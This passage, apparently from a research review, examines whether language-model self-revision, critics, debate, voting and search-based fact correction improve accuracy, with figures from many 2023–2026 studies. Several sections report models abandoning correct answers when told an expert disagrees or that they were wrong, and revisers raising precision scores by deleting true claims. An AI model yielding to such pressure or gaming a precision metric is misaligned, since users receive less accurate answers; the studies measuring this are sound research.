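Revision can repair some answers and break others, so it makes sense to revise only those likely to benefit. Zhang trained a small classifier to decide whether to request a revision, based on features of the first answer such as the model's confidence and whether the format was valid. The classifier decides before any critique or second answer is written, unlike the related approach of filtering by a critic's verdict.

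Always revising cut Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on BoolQ from 80.8% to 72.3%, while selective revision raised it to 86.0%. The classifier that chose which revisions to keep blocked most of the harmful ones and kept enough of the useful ones to improve accuracy.

In other cases the classifier reduced or erased the gains from revision. Qwen3-Coder-30B rose from 56.1% to 83.7% on Corr2Cause when it revised every answer, but stayed at 56.1% with the classifier. A smaller DeepSeek-R1 model reached 77.8% by always revising and 71.3% with the classifier. For Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K, the classifier added only 0.6 points to the 25.5 gained from revision alone. A developer who compared the classifier's results only with the unrevised answers would have credited it with the whole improvement.

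Zhang's system also chose one policy for each combination of model and test: never revise, always revise, or let the classifier decide. It chose the classifier for 24 of the 28 models on BoolQ, but for only 11 of 28 on GSM8K, and it chose always revising for another 11 on GSM8K. In 10 of the 82 combinations, the chosen policy was less accurate than never revising.

*Return or Revise?* reports steadier but smaller benefits from selecting which drafts to revise. Revision already raised accuracy by 6 to 10 points in its set-ups, so a perfect selector could have improved accuracy further only by keeping the 3.05% to 3.33% of drafts that revision spoiled. A trained selector added between 1.0 and 1.5 points. The share of drafts it sent for revision varied from 30% to 74% between training runs, but this had little effect on accuracy, mainly because many of the extra revisions left the answer unchanged.

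Zhang acknowledges that the study covers no commercial frontier models and that different models ran under different prompts and length limits. About half of Phi-4-reasoning-plus's first attempts at GSM8K hit the length limit before the model had finished reasoning. The selective revision results are the least secure, because Zhang could not confirm that every classifier was tested only on questions it had not seen during tuning. The counts of models that lost accuracy depend on the prompts but not on the classifiers. The study is also limited as evidence about factual questions, because none of its three tests requires a model to recall a fact about the world. BoolQ comes closest, but it supplies a passage with each question.

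### When somebody else objects

The formula applies to a separate critic as well as to self-revision, because it only counts repairs and breakages, but Zhang's rates may not carry over. A separate critic may find errors that the answering model overlooks, which would raise the recovery rate. A model may also give in more easily to a critic's objection than to a request to double-check.

Tang and Lin (2026), in *When Expert Disagreement Hurts*, provide the best evidence on how readily models abandon their answers when challenged. They gave five models 1,989 yes-or-no questions in medicine, science and law, each with an excerpt meant to settle the answer. After a model answered, they told it that another assistant had given the opposite answer, without providing any reasons. When the prompt described that assistant as a specialist in the field, accuracy fell for all five models, by 1.9 to 16.1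 points.

Under this pressure, GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash changed their wrong answers 1.1 to 2.9 times as often as their right ones. But because most of their answers were right to begin with, those ratios would have had to be three to five times higher to keep accuracy from falling.

Most of the newer models tested also lost accuracy. On a smaller set of 250 questions, GPT-5.6-terra lost 8.8 points and Grok 4.5 lost 4.8. Claude Opus 4.8 hardly ever changed its answer and was the only model whose accuracy did not fall.

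These losses overstate the danger of an ordinary critic. The disagreeing assistant objected to every answer, so it was in effect a critic with 100% recall and a 100% false-alarm rate, and its objections gave no information about whether an answer was right. The results for GPT-4o-mini can be used to estimate the effect of a better critic. In a version of the test where the supposed expert also gave a two-sentence argument, 91.8% of the model's first answers were right. The model corrected 70.0% of its errors but abandoned 27.7% of its right answers, so its accuracy fell by 19.7 points.

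A critic might instead object to only 70% of the wrong answers and 10% of the right ones, like the example critic used earlier to explain precision. If GPT-4o-mini changed its answers after objections at the same rates as before, revision would repair about 4.0 answers in 100 and break 2.5. That would be a small gain of 1.5 points, even though about six in ten of the critic's objections would be mistaken. With this reviser, accuracy would stay the same if the critic's recall were about 4.4 times its false-alarm rate.

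The estimate is rough. A real critic would probably argue better when it was right, and its false alarms might mostly involve answers the reviser was already unsure of. In this version of the test, the model also didn't see its first answer as its own earlier message in the conversation, so the rates may differ from those in a normal revision.

How the system presents the objection also matters. When the prompt added "but they may be wrong" after describing the disagreeing expert, Claude Sonnet 4 changed 1.4% of its answers instead of 7.8%. Tang and Lin also tried telling models to revise only if the excerpt supported the change. When the disagreement came without an argument, this instruction cut the number of correct answers that three models abandoned from 171 to 76. It helped much less when the disagreement came with an argument, and for the newer models it made no significant difference.

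### Being told "you were wrong"

When a reviser abandons a right answer, either the critic's verdict or its reasons could be the cause. Chang and Geng (2026), in *Epistemic Regret Minimization*, tested the two separately, using short scenarios in which the tempting answer confuses correlation with causation. A separate critic, GPT-4o, read the scenario and the answering model's reasoning, but not the answer key, and pointed out weaknesses such as a possible common cause that the model had ignored. Some revisers received only this critique, some were told only that their answer was incorrect, and some received both.

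The table gives the results for GPT-4 Turbo. The last column applies the accuracy formula to the model's initial accuracy of 87.5%, assuming the same message followed every answer.

| Message to the reviser | Recovery rate | Harm rate | Implied change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Are you sure?" | 53.5% | 6.1% | +1 point |
| Told it was incorrect, no critique | 81.8% | 30.6% | −17 points |
| Critique only | 55.9% | 0% | +7 points |
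| Critique, and told it was incorrect | 84.7% | 10.2% | +2 points |

When GPT-4 Turbo was told only that its answer was wrong, it abandoned nearly a third of its right answers, but when it was shown only the critique, it abandoned none. GPT-5.2 showed the same pattern, abandoning 30% of its right answers after the bare statement, none after the critique, and 27% after the two together. Chang and Geng conclude that the content of the critique is safe and that the verdict makes a reviser overturn good answers.

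However, these harm rates come from only about 49 right answers per condition, and zero out of 49 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 6%. At 6%, the critique would do hardly any better than "Are you sure?". The GPT-5.2 figures have another problem, since that model got nearly all of the 1,360 scenarios wrong in this run, which would leave only about 10 right answers to test.

A companion test in the same paper covered six models with 20 right answers each. Asking "Are you sure?" made GPT-5.2 abandon four of its 20 right answers, but none in the larger test. The paper also reports harm rates of 0.5% and 8% for critiques in the 20-case test, which is impossible because any rate based on 20 cases must be a multiple of 5%. The direction of the main result is believable, but the exact percentages deserve little weight.

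It also seems to conflict with Tang and Lin's work, where adding an argument to an expert's disagreement raised the rate at which models changed their answers by 13 to 36 percentage points. They warn that differences in prompt length make this estimate unreliable. The two studies also used different kinds of argument. Tang and Lin had a model argue for a particular answer, whether or not it was right, while Chang and Geng's critic named weaknesses in the reasoning and left the conclusion to the reviser. If the reasoning was sound, the critic may have found little to object to. A false alarm about a date is closer to Tang and Lin's arguments, because it names a specific wrong answer and may come with a plausible reason. So a critique may still do harm even if it leaves out the word "incorrect".

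### Where a critique step helps

Some results from 2026 look much better than Huang and colleagues' work would suggest. In Chang and Geng's experiment, critique led GPT-4 Turbo to fix 90.5% of its wrong answers, compared with 31.4% when the researchers simply asked "Are you sure?". But they sent back only wrong answers, told the model it had been wrong, and based the critique on the benchmark's own explanation of the error. The model was again getting information from the answer key, and Chang and Geng acknowledge that a real system would need some other way to decide when to intervene.

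Without that help, the critique recovered about as many errors as "Are you sure?", as the table shows. Its content still mattered for GPT-4 Turbo, where the causal critique recovered 55.9% of errors and one of similar length that avoided causal ideas recovered only 34.5%. For GPT-5.2, both kinds recovered over 90%, so the stronger model seems to have needed only a prompt to recheck its answer.

*Refining Over Resampling* (Bilal, Mohsin and colleagues, 2026) tested critique in mathematics without an answer key. A model attempts each problem eight times, then takes each attempt through four rounds of extending or rewriting the working, criticising it and correcting it. The method selects the most common final answer. This vote protects against harmful revisions, because one attempt that goes from right to wrong can't change the result if most of the others agree on the right answer.

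On the MATH-500 problem set, Qwen2.5-1.5B, a very small model, scored 29.4% when it voted over eight unrevised attempts and 58.0% with the full method. The critique added only 2.4 points of that improvement, since the model still scored 55.6% when Bilal and colleagues removed the critique step and kept the rewriting. For the stronger Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the critique added 1.2 points, raising the score from 80.4% to 81.6%.

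Across all five sets of problems, the critique step added an average of 3.8 points for the weaker model and 1.9 for the stronger one. Some sets are so small that the weaker model's biggest gain, from zero to 6.7% on a 2025 competition, amounts to two problems out of 30. Still, critique did not worsen the result in any of the ten comparisons. The accuracy formula would predict a larger gain for the weaker model, which has more wrong answers to repair and fewer right ones to lose.

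The comparison with resampling is less fair because the full method generates 104 pieces of text per problem (eight attempts, plus four rounds of three steps for each), while the simple vote generates eight. The researchers report the extra computation but did not test a vote that used the same amount, and that comparison overturned the case for debate in 2023. The version without critique also used less computation than the full method, so a few extra attempts might have closed the gap of one or two points.

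When revising a mathematical answer, a model that made an arithmetic slip can also redo the sum and get a different result. With a factual question there is often nothing to recalculate, for example when the model has learned the wrong year for the opening of the Suez Canal.

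## Critics that rely on what they remember

The usual argument for a memory-only critic is that checking an answer is easier than producing one. For example, a proof may take years to find, but a reader who could never have found it can still check whether each step follows. Arithmetic is often easier to check too. A critic can reject 3,906 as the product of 47 and 83 without doing the full multiplication, because 7 × 3 is 21, so the last digit must be 1.

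Suppose a draft says that an obscure eighteenth-century engraver was born on 12 March 1741. The draft has no steps to inspect, and 21 March 1741 would look just as plausible. The critic can tell which date is right only if it remembers when the engraver was born, in which case it could have answered the question itself. Checking an isolated fact from memory is therefore no easier than answering from memory. A critic could still catch some errors by reasoning, for instance if the draft also said the engraver finished an apprenticeship in 1739, but only when the draft contradicts itself or something else the critic knows.

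A critic that relies on memory may still catch errors, because a model may know more than its draft shows. A model that gets a fact wrong in the middle of a long answer can get it right when asked about that claim alone, and a second model may have learned something the first did not. Recent models know enough for this to matter, since GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 5 did much better than chance when Niwa and colleagues had them judge claims from memory.

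### Asking again without the draft

Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues (2023), in *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models*, built a method on this reply. One model does all the work from memory:

1. It drafts an answer.
2. It reads the draft and writes questions that would test its claims, such as "When did the Suez Canal open?"
3. It answers each question in a separate prompt that doesn't contain the draft.
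4. It compares these answers with the draft and rewrites the draft where they conflict.

The third step matters because models tend to repeat what is in their prompt. If the prompt includes a draft that says 1859, the model is likely to write 1859 again. When the researchers kept the draft in the prompt while the model answered, 60.8% of the facts in its biographies were supported. Answering each question separately raised that to 63.7%, and adding an explicit comparison of each answer with the draft raised it to 71.4%.

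The wording of the questions also mattered. On one set of lists, 22% of the final entries were right with open questions, compared with 19% with yes-or-no questions. In a few examples, ChatGPT tended to agree with whatever fact a yes-or-no question contained. This is a problem for an ordinary critic, which reads the draft and then has to decide whether "1859" is right.

The main tests used Llama 65B, which Meta released in 2023, so the numbers are mostly of historical interest. The table shows the average number of right and wrong items per answer. The biography figures are estimates based on the average number of facts and the average share that were supported.

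| Task | Right items, draft → final | Wrong items, draft → final |
|---|---|---|
| Lists of people born in a given city | 0.59 → 0.38 | 2.95 → 0.68 |
| Biographies | 9.3 → 8.8 | 7.3 → 3.5 |

The trade-off is good on the biographies, where the method removed about half of the errors and very few correct facts. On the lists, it removed more than three-quarters of the wrong names but also over a third of the correct ones, a loss that Dhuliawala and colleagues call relatively small. The share of correct names still rose from 17% to 36%.

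A third test gives better evidence that the method can draw out knowledge the model had but didn't use. It used 418 questions that each had several short answers, such as who invented the printing press and when. The model included 46% of the correct answers, up from 38%, so it was adding facts as well as deleting errors.

Dhuliawala and colleagues also report that only about 17% of the names in the draft lists were right, while the model answered about 70% of the checking questions correctly. These figures come from different questions, so they don't directly show that checking is easier. To list politicians born in Boston, a model has to go from a city to people, whereas "Where was this politician born?" starts from the person, which is how biographies usually present the fact. The method worked partly because it could replace a hard question with an easier one, which isn't possible for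 the engraver's date of birth.

A critic that relies on memory will still accept a wrong date it learned in training. *Reducing Hallucinations in Large Language Models Through Integrated Self-Verification and Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) points out this weakness in specialised fields such as engineering, where answers depend on detailed and often updated information.

### Letting several copies compare answers

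Du, Li and colleagues (2023) tested another early method in *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate*. Three copies of GPT-3.5 answered a question separately. Each copy then read the others' answers and updated its own, for two rounds. The researchers compared this with a single answer and with a single copy that criticised its own answer.

| Test | One answer | Self-critique | Debate |
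|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies of computer scientists | 66.0% | 68.3% | 73.8% |
| MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions) | 63.9% | 57.7% | 71.1% |

The copies tended to give different answers when the model was unsure of a fact. During the debate they either dropped the disputed fact or settled on one version, which was more often right than the original answers. When all the copies agreed from the start, it was very hard to persuade one to change its answer. This helps when the shared answer is right, but it also means that debate between identical copies is unlikely to correct a shared mistake.

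These gains are less certain than they look. The exam result comes from only 100 questions, which leaves a margin of almost five points on each score. ChatGPT checked each biography against a list of facts from Wikipedia, answering "yes", "no" or "uncertain". The score left out the uncertain cases, so a biography that omitted a disputed fact probably lost no points.

The larger problem is a missing comparison with voting. Debate produces several answers per question, and taking the most common of several answers often improves accuracy even if the copies never communicate. Du and colleagues included such a vote in their mathematics tests but left it out of the factual ones because the answers were hard to compare. That is a fair reason for the biographies, but votes on a multiple-choice exam are easy to count. Huang and colleagues later compared voting and debate on school mathematics, using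 the same number of responses for each, and voting was more accurate.

### Why a vote can beat a discussion

Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) offer a mathematical explanation in *Debate or Vote*. In their model, each copy divides a certain amount of belief among the possible answers and picks one at random, with probability proportional to its belief in that answer. After a round of debate, each copy adds one unit of belief to an answer for every copy, itself included, that gave that answer.

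Suppose five copies each start with 6 units on 1869 and 4 on 1859, so each has a 60% chance of giving the right year. On average, three of the five will say 1869, which moves each copy's belief to (6 + 3)/(10 + 5), or 60% again. In a lucky round all five say 1869 and belief rises to 73%. In an unlucky one only a single copy does, and it falls to 47%. Averaged over all the possible rounds, nothing changes. In general, if a copy has *A* units of belief, a share *p* of it on the right answer, and reads *n* answers that are each right with probability *p*, its expected new share is

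(*Ap* + *np*) / (*A* + *n*) = *p*

Voting, by contrast, combines the copies' independent answers before the copies influence each other. If each copy is right 60% of the time, the majority of five copies is right 68% of the time, and the majority of 101 is right about 98% of the time. Choi and colleagues prove that the vote's chance of being right approaches 100% as the number of voters grows, as long as the right answer is the most likely one to begin with.

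That condition is a serious limitation for factual questions. If each copy has a 40% chance of giving the correct answer, 1869, and otherwise says 1859, a majority vote of five copies is right 32% of the time, and a vote of 101 about 2%. Voting therefore makes the false answer more likely, while debate, under the same assumptions, leaves the expected belief in 1869 at 40%.

In their experiments, voting mostly beat debate. Averaged over seven tests, Qwen2.5-7B scored 72.1% with one answer, 73.8% after two rounds of debate among five copies, and 76.9% with a simple vote. Llama-3.1-8B scored 62.0%, 69.3% and 72.4% respectively. Voting also took less computation, because it used only the five initial answers, a third as many as two rounds of debate.

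A well-informed critic violates two of the proof's assumptions. The first is that every copy starts with the same beliefs. Suppose a critic is right 90% of the time. If the reviser counts the critic's answer as one unit, the reviser's expected belief in 1869 rises from 60% to 63%. If it trusts the critic enough to count the answer as ten units, its expected belief rises to 75%. Choi and colleagues extend their result to mixed groups, where a measure of collective belief still stays the same on average, presumably because the better-informed members lose confidence as the others gain it. But a critic doesn't need to revise its own view, and the user sees only the reviser's answer.

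The second assumption is that the copies count answers and ignore the reasons for them. If a sound objection is more persuasive than an unsound one, revision can improve accuracy even when the critic knows no more than the reviser. Choi and colleagues estimated the most that could be gained this way by using the answer key to stop copies from abandoning right answers. Accuracy on a medical exam rose to 89.0% after five rounds, compared with 80.5% for ordinary debate. Without the answer key, a system would need very good critiques to come close to that.

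### Ten copies over three rounds

Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Cost of Consensus*, tried to separate the effect of reading other copies' reasoning from the effect of answering again. Teams of ten identical copies of a model gave initial answers in the first round and revised them in the next two. In the debate condition, each copy saw the answers and reasoning of the other nine. In the isolated condition, it saw only its own previous answer. In a third condition, it saw reasoning about unrelated problems, to test whether a longer prompt alone changed the result. All three conditions ended in a vote.

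The tests were a harder version of the GSM8K school mathematics problems and a selection of MMLU questions on physics, mathematics, logic, econometrics and accounting. The last two columns show how many tokens, the word fragments that models read and write, each method used per problem.

| Test and model | Debate | Unrelated reasoning | Isolated revision | Tokens, debate | Tokens, isolated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
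| Mathematics, Qwen2.5-7B | 58.8% | 63.2% | 61.0% | 18,240 | 5,396 |
| Mathematics, Ministral-3-8B | 20.7% | 31.3% | 48.3% | 23,816 | 10,707 |
| Mathematics, Llama-3.1-8B | 39.3% | 40.3% | 41.0% | 17,809 | 5,335 |
| Exam, Qwen2.5-7B | 60.7% | 65.0% | 66.7% | 17,401 | 6,170 |
| Exam, Ministral-3-8B | 62.0% | 65.3% | 65.3% | 28,631 | 12,831 |
| Exam, Llama-3.1-8B | 45.0% | 43.7% | 47.7% | 18,723 | 7,009 |

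Debate did worse than isolated revision in every row, although both differences for Llama could be due to chance. It also used 2.2 to 3.4 times as many tokens, mostly because each copy read the output of nine others. Reasoning about the wrong problem did less harm than reasoning about the right one in five of the six rows.

In Bertalanič and Fortuna's study, Qwen's copies corrected 18.9% of their wrong exam answers between rounds and abandoned 12.9% of their right ones. By the formula for revision, gains and losses at those rates cancel out when about 59% of answers are right. Qwen was already close to that, with 57% for a single attempt and 60% for the individual copies after debate, so the exchange was adding almost nothing, much as the theory of Choi and colleagues predicts. This is a simpler explanation than Bertalanič and Fortuna's. They describe the exchange as constructive and place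 much of the blame on the vote, which they say spoiled it.

The isolated condition used ten copies and a vote, so its success doesn't mean that one model can reliably correct itself. In mathematics, though, revision gave Qwen correct answers to some problems that all ten copies had first got wrong. At least one of the ten first answers was right on 39.7% of the problems, so no vote on those answers could have scored higher. After isolated revision, the vote scored 61.0%. The first prompt limited the working to four lines, which may explain part of the improvement.

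Bertalanič and Fortuna also tested a single copy of Qwen on the exam, giving it up to ten times the usual output limit and telling it to consider each option carefully. It scored 66.7%, the same as ten copies with isolated revision and six points more than the debate, while using fewer tokens (619). The study covers only small models, and its exam questions mostly test reasoning.

### A critic that reads all the attempts

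A critic could also replace the vote by reading all the attempts and choosing the best one. *RTLC* (Morandi, 2026) tested this with Claude 3.7 Sonnet on JudgeBench, where the model has to pick the correct answer in each of 350 pairs. The questions cover general knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and code, so JudgeBench tests judging and only partly tests factual knowledge.

The model was right 64.6% of the time with an ordinary prompt. Asking it to explain the topic to a beginner before deciding raised that to 74.0%, and a vote over ten such attempts raised it to 77.7%. When the model read and criticised all ten attempts before choosing an answer, instead of using a vote, it was right 78.6% of the time. The critique contributed 0.9 points of the 14-point gain, or about three questions out of 350.

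In principle, a critic can side with a minority that has the better argument, which a vote can't do. Morandi reports that the critic disagreed with the vote on 24 questions and was right on 18 of them. That would have put the critic 12 questions ahead, which doesn't fit a gain of about three, so one of the figures is probably wrong. In some of the failures, all ten attempts contained the same mistake, so the critic had no correct attempt to choose.

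### Evidence for mixed models

The strongest contrary evidence comes from *EdgeJury* (Kumar, 2026), which combines different models. It uses two copies of Llama-3.1-8B, one smaller Llama model and one Mistral model, each with different instructions. All four answer the question, then review the answers without knowing which model wrote them. A "chairman" model reads the answers and reviews and writes the final answer.

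Kumar tested EdgeJury on TruthfulQA, 817 questions chosen because people often answer them with a popular falsehood. A single Llama-3.1-8B scored 62.8%, a vote over five of its answers scored 68.1%, a vote of three different models scored 67.8%, and EdgeJury scored 76.2%. Without the reviews, EdgeJury scored only slightly higher than the votes, at 68.6%, so critique accounted for most of its advantage over them in this test.

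The comparison doesn't use equal computation. EdgeJury makes ten calls to a model, one of which only labels the finished answer, and uses about 3,900 tokens per question, while the vote of five uses about 2,400. The version without reviews makes four fewer calls than the full system, so comparing those two doesn't separate the effect of the reviews' content from the effect of the extra computation. A fair test would have given the vote about eight answers. Kumar didn't run that test, but going from three answers to five added only 1.7 points, so three more would probably not have closed an eight-point gap.

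EdgeJury's design probably helps explain why it succeeded where debate failed. Unlike the ten-copy teams, it uses several models, gives them different roles, asks for specific faults and leaves the final decision to one model. The study doesn't compare mixed models with identical ones under the same procedure, so the benefit could come from any of these differences. The type of question also matters. A model that repeats a popular falsehood may well have learned the truth too, and an objection may be enough to make it give the correct answer.

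### Disagreement as a warning

Even if models can't correct each other from memory, their disagreement could warn a user that an answer is unreliable. To provide this warning, EdgeJury splits its final answer into claims and checks how many of the four original answers support each one. It labelled every claim as consistent for 85.4% of the TruthfulQA questions, and 88.7% of those answers were right.

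However, something is probably wrong with the reported figures. If EdgeJury was right 76.2% of the time overall, those percentages imply that only about 3% of the remaining answers were right, far fewer than random guessing would get on multiple-choice questions. This is also a reason for caution about the system's other results.

A better-tested version of the idea, semantic entropy, uses only one model. It measures how much the answers differ in meaning when the same model answers a question several times. *CHORD* (Deng, Fang and colleagues, 2026) compared it with other ways of detecting hallucinations. Given one wrong and one right answer chosen at random from Llama-3.1-8B's responses, semantic entropy rated the wrong one as more suspicious about 71% of the time. Guessing would score 50%, and the model's stated confidence scored only 53%.

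CHORD detects hallucinations from a model's internal activity rather than from disagreement. Deng and colleagues trained detectors on the internal activity of several models and tested them on models from a family left out of the training. A detector trained on the raw activity did no better than chance on a new model. One trained on simple relationships between the words' internal representations scored 62% to 67%, and CHORD, which learns more complex relationships, outperformed the other methods they tested. CHORD could catch hallucinations that disagreement misses, but it requires access to a model's internals, which companies rarely give to outsiders.

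Disagreement is also informative only if the answers are independent. In Bertalanič and Fortuna's exam test, debate raised average agreement among copies of Qwen to 90%, compared with 82% when the copies revised their answers alone, but accuracy was six points lower after debate. A developer using agreement to judge reliability should measure it before the models read each other's answers. Even then, agreement can't reveal a mistake that all the models have learned.

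### Facts compared with reasoning

The same method can affect calculation and knowledge very differently. Choi and colleagues had five copies of a model answer arithmetic problems and questions from a professional medical exam.

| Model and test | One answer | Vote of five | Debate, two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, arithmetic | 81.4% | 99.0% | 76.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, medicine | 78.7% | 79.4% | 80.5% |
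| Llama-3.1-8B, arithmetic | 73.2% | 89.0% | 82.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, medicine | 74.4% | 82.0% | 78.7% |

Voting nearly eliminated Qwen's arithmetic errors but corrected almost none of its medical ones. A likely reason is that arithmetic slips vary from one attempt to the next, while a gap in medical knowledge affects every attempt. This is only a difference of degree, because medical questions also require reasoning, and Llama gained 7.6 points on the medical exam with voting, so some of its errors there must have varied too. Qwen answered three more of the 272 medical questions correctly with debate than with voting.

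EdgeJury shows a similar pattern within TruthfulQA. Cross-review added 18.7 points on trick questions and 12.4 on common misconceptions, but only 2.1 on simple factual questions. A trick question usually contains an error. One of Kumar's examples, from a separate test, asks how many animals Moses took on the ark. A model that falls for it has probably read many times that the ark was Noah's, so a reviewer only has to notice the mismatch. A simple factual question has no such mismatch to notice.

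Memory-only critics are therefore most useful when the model has the relevant knowledge but failed to use it, and when its errors vary between attempts. They are least useful for facts that appear rarely in training data. Dhuliawala and colleagues' results on biographies fit this. Their method scored 71.4% overall, while PerplexityAI, which searches for documents before it answers, scored 61.6%. PerplexityAI did better on very rare facts.

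## Critics that look up evidence

A critic with search can check a fact it doesn't remember, such as an obscure engraver's birth date, by finding a page that gives the date and comparing it with the draft. This removes the main weakness of critics that rely on memory alone, but the critic now has to find the right page, read it correctly and decide what to do when no page settles the question.

### Checking a short answer

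Most critics that use evidence split an answer into atomic claims, which are single statements they can check separately. Suppose the Suez draft has an extra sentence and its only error is the year the canal opened: "The Suez Canal joins the Mediterranean to the Red Sea. It opened to shipping in 1859. Egypt nationalised it in 1956 and still owns it. The French empress Eugénie attended the opening."

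| Step | On the Suez draft | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Split the answer into claims | Five claims, with "It opened" rewritten as "The Suez Canal opened" | Inventing a claim, such as "Egypt has always owned the canal" |
| Choose which to check | Both dates, the owner and the empress, but not the geography | Skipping a false claim that looks like common knowledge |
| Retrieve evidence | A few search results for each claim | Finding pages on the right subject that don't cover the claim |
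| Label each claim | 1859 contradicted, 1956 and the owner supported, the empress unsettled | Counting a real page as support for something it doesn't state |
| Write the critique | "The canal opened in 1869. No source found for the empress." | Reporting "no evidence found" as "false" |
| Revise the answer | 1859 becomes 1869 | Deleting the true sentence about the empress |
| Check the revision | Label the new claims in the same way | Approving the revision because it has fewer unsupported claims |

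Work on the canal began in 1859, so a search for the canal and that year will return many genuine pages that mention both, and a careless critic would mark the claim as supported. *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier* (2026) describes a test with traps of this kind. The test uses one long report on 25 topics, from beekeeping to black holes, with 624 pairs of a claim and a citation. Most of the pairs are sound. The rest contain planted factual errors, working links to irrelevant pages, or plausible sources that don't support the claim. A critic that checks only whether the link works and the topic matches will accept the plausible sources.

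Evidence can also lead a critic to reject a true answer. *RAG-Critic* (Dong, Jin and colleagues, 2025) sorts errors made by 15 open models that were given retrieved documents into seven broad types. Three of these concern the documents, which can be incomplete, irrelevant or wrong. In the paper's worked example, a user asks which mode shortwave broadcasting uses. The draft answer appears to be "Amplitude Modulation". The critic marks it as an error, and the corrected answer is "Olivia and MFSK". Those are digital modes used by radio amateurs, while most shortwave broadcasters use amplitude modulation. The system seems to have replaced a true answer with a worse one that matched its documents or its answer key.

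### How deletion raises precision

Researchers usually score these systems by factual precision, the share of an answer's claims that the evidence supports. A reviser can raise this score by deleting claims, including true ones.

Suppose an answer makes 20 claims, 14 true and 6 false, and a complete answer would contain 25 facts. The critic finds support for 10 of the true claims and contradicts 3 of the false ones. The other 7 claims are unsettled, and 4 of them are true. The table shows the results of different policies, with precision calculated from which claims are actually true.

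| Policy | True claims | False claims | Precision | Share of the 25 facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the draft alone | 14 | 6 | 70% | 56% |
| Keep only supported claims | 10 | 0 | 100% | 40% |
| Correct contradicted claims, delete unsettled ones | 13 | 0 | 100% | 52% |
| Correct contradicted claims, keep unsettled ones | 17 | 3 | 85% | 68% |

Keeping only supported claims gives perfect precision, but the answer loses four of its 14 correct facts. The policy that also repairs three errors has the same precision. The last policy gives the user the most correct facts but has lower precision than either. The best policy depends on the use. For example, someone looking up a drug dose would probably prefer a short answer with no errors. A reviser could also keep the unsettled claims and mark them as unconfirmed.

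Jafari, Allan and Iyyer (2026), in *Beyond Precision*, measured both sides of this trade-off. To measure factual recall, the equivalent of the last column above, they retrieved documents for each question, extracted the facts a good answer should include, and counted how many the model's answer covered. On LongForm, a set of varied writing prompts, GPT-4o-mini had a precision of 33% and a recall of 7%. Jafari and colleagues conclude that models are generally better at precision than recall, although several showed the reverse on LongFact, another of their three tests.

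Their results also show that a strict deletion policy could remove most of an answer. GPT-4o-mini's biographies contained about 28 claims each, and the retrieved evidence supported about 13% of them, so deleting the rest would leave about four. Most of the unsupported claims in the study were missing from the evidence rather than contradicted by it. The low percentage therefore partly reflects how little the search found, and many of the deleted claims could well have been true.

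### From CRITIC to FactCorrector

Gou, Shao and colleagues introduced CRITIC, an early system of this type, in 2023. The model writes a search query about its own answer, reads the results and revises, then repeats the process and chooses the most plausible version. CRITIC uses only prompts, with no extra training. A later method, RAC (Li and Flanigan, 2025), splits the answer into individual claims and checks each one against retrieved documents before correcting it.

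Carnerero-Cano, Pronesti and colleagues (2026), in *FACTCORRECTOR*, tested both against their own more elaborate method from IBM Research. FactCorrector splits the answer into claims, replaces pronouns with names, and runs a Google search for each claim. It reads up to three results per claim and up to 4,000 characters of each. A model then classifies each passage as supporting a claim, contradicting it or doing neither, and estimates how certain that relation is. It also compares passages with each other.

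FactCorrector combines these relations into a probability that each claim is true. Every claim starts at 50%, and supporting passages raise the probability while contradicting ones lower it. FactCorrector labels a claim true if it ends above 50%, false if it ends below, and unverified only if it ends at exactly 50%, which will mostly happen when the search has found nothing relevant. So if the only relevant page weakly contradicts a claim, FactCorrector labels the claim false.

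The reviser receives the false claims, the passages connected to them, and the list of unverified claims. It is instructed to correct the false claims, remove any unverified claim that the passages can't settle, and reflect all the evidence even if the result contradicts itself. In one example given to the reviser, a source says that George has three siblings but then lists four names. The recommended answer is "Either George has three siblings, or George has four siblings."

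FactCorrector then scores the revision and keeps it only if factual precision has risen. If the score is still below a chosen threshold, the process repeats. The method takes a lot of computation because it compares every claim with every passage. An answer with 18 claims and three pages for each claim could need 972 comparisons in a single pass.

To test correction methods, the researchers built VELI5, a set of 17,522 questions from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. Half of the answers are the top-voted replies from the forum. Mixtral-8x22B, an open model from Mistral, wrote deliberately wrong answers for the other half. Some of the errors are glaring, such as the claim that Satoshi Nakamoto, the creator of Bitcoin, stayed anonymous by using his real name and giving interviews. FactCorrector produced the corrections in VELI5, so they are a poor standard for judging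 other methods, although the abstract describes them as ground truth. The main experiments instead score each revision against search results.

### Evidence compared with memory

Carnerero-Cano and colleagues also tested two simpler methods. In one, a model rewrote the answer from memory. In the other, it received search results for the question and was told to ignore what it already knew. They tested all the methods on four open models: Meta's Llama-3.3-70B, IBM's Granite-4.0-small, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and Mixtral-8x22B. The table shows the average change in factual precision across the four models, in percentage points, calculated from the paper's before-and-after scores.

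| Method | VELI5 | Biographies | AskHist (history questions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CRITIC | +9.5 | +10.0 | −4.5 |
| Rewrite from memory | +17.0 | −1.3 | −8.5 |
| Rewrite with search results for the question | +17.0 | +20.0 | −2.5 |
| FactCorrector | +20.8 | +21.5 | +1.3 |

On biographies, nearly all the improvement came from evidence. Rewriting from memory gave no improvement on average, while FactCorrector and the plain search results each added at least 20 points. This fits the expectation that critics relying only on memory are weak on isolated facts.

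On VELI5, by contrast, rewriting from memory did nearly as well as FactCorrector's use of evidence, with final precision differing by only one or two points for three of the four models. The researchers suggest that the models had seen the Reddit questions in training. The planted errors may also have been too easy to correct without evidence, such as the claim that using your real name keeps you anonymous.

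The results give little support to FactCorrector's more complicated design. A single search on the question improved biographies almost as much as searching for every claim and combining the results. RAC did about as well as either when the researchers measured each answer's improvement relative to its starting score. Only 25 of the 48 comparisons in their table are statistically significant at the 5% level, although they report that FactCorrector "consistently and significantly outperforms all baselines". Of the 12 comparisons with RAC, 4 are significant, and none of those is on biographies.

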